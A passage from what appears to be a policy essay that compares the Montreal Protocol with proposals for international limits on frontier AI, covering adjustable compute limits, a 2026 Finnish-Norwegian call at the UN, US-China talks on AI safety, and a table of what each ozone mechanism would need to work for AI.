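Whether limits are expected to tighten or loosen also affects what companies do. CFC producers prepared for tighter limits by investing in substitutes. If AI companies expect limits to loosen, they will build data centres and prepare larger training runs, and every month of delay will cost them money. Finke himself warns that developers could spend a fixed period preparing to expand. Loosening limits only after progress in safety would give companies a better reason to invest in safety, but also a reason to meet the wording of the condition rather than its purpose.

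### Who would call governments together

In *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), the leaders of Finland and Norway asked UN members in September 2026 to explore an institution that could set standards, enable verification and "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed". The timing of these meetings would depend on advances in AI, whereas the ozone treaty's reviews take place at fixed intervals. The proposal also calls for mandatory testing before companies release models and for shared reporting of serious incidents.

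This would suit AI better than a fixed timetable if governments could agree on how to measure capability and find out quickly when a company had crossed a threshold. But it would only oblige them to meet. The call does not specify what they should do next, and a model that has crossed the threshold may be dangerous before they decide.

Representatives of 20 countries and the European Commission had signed the text by the time Finland published it. The signatories included the Netherlands, home to ASML, and Singapore, which came under the new American licence requirement two months later. The United States and China had not signed (The Hague Insider, *21 countries across Europe, Africa, Asia and Australia push for tougher AI*, 2026). An AI agreement would need them to change much, just as the ozone treaty needed the largest producers.

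The American government opposes a strong international body. At a Security Council meeting that month, the White House science adviser Michael Kratsios warned that talks on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). In Bridgetown, Guterres asked governments to develop a common framework for managing AI risks within a year.

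The US government has been more willing to deal with China directly. In September, Trump and Xi agreed on a channel for AI safety, according to CBS News's *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). In November, they agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Any limit on how capable AI may become would depend most on these two governments.

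### Whether Montreal is the right precedent

Campaigners for a pause, including the group PauseAI, cite the Montreal Protocol as evidence that governments can agree to give up a profitable technology. Governments did agree to give up CFCs, but substitutes allowed people to keep using refrigerators, and nobody has yet found a comparable substitute for frontier AI.

Finke uses the ozone agreements more selectively. He borrows the idea of settling some questions later but regards START, the 1991 treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union to reduce their nuclear weapons, as perhaps the closest precedent. Scher and colleagues also rely mainly on arms control. They expect members to draw on their experience of restricting nuclear and chemical weapons research, and to intervene against serious violations if sanctions fail. Trager and colleagues take their models from aviation, shipping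 and the rules against money laundering.

Arms control is a better guide than the Montreal Protocol to relations between the United States and China, since each would be giving up a possible military advantage and would insist on verifying the other's compliance. The Protocol is more useful for working out how to bring the many countries that could later buy chips or host data centres into an agreement. The table lists what each of the Protocol's mechanisms would still need before it could work for AI.

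| Device | Why it could work for ozone | Closest AI version | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Trade ban** | Parties controlled the main markets, had their own reason to exclude outsiders, and traded freely with countries that joined | Selling chips and chipmaking machines only to members | A believable promise to lift controls on China; steady cooperation among chip suppliers; limits on what better algorithms can do with fewer chips |
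| **Payments** | Donors could estimate the cost of converting a factory and pay for specific cuts | Access to shared compute for countries that accept limits | A way to value a strategic lead; conditions on the use of shared chips; donors willing to pay |
| **Adjustable limits** | The goal was zero, companies gained from tighter limits, and a year's delay did little harm | Compute limits that a small council can change; meetings when AI crosses a capability threshold | An agreed measure of danger; decisions within weeks or months; a test for when it is safe to relax |
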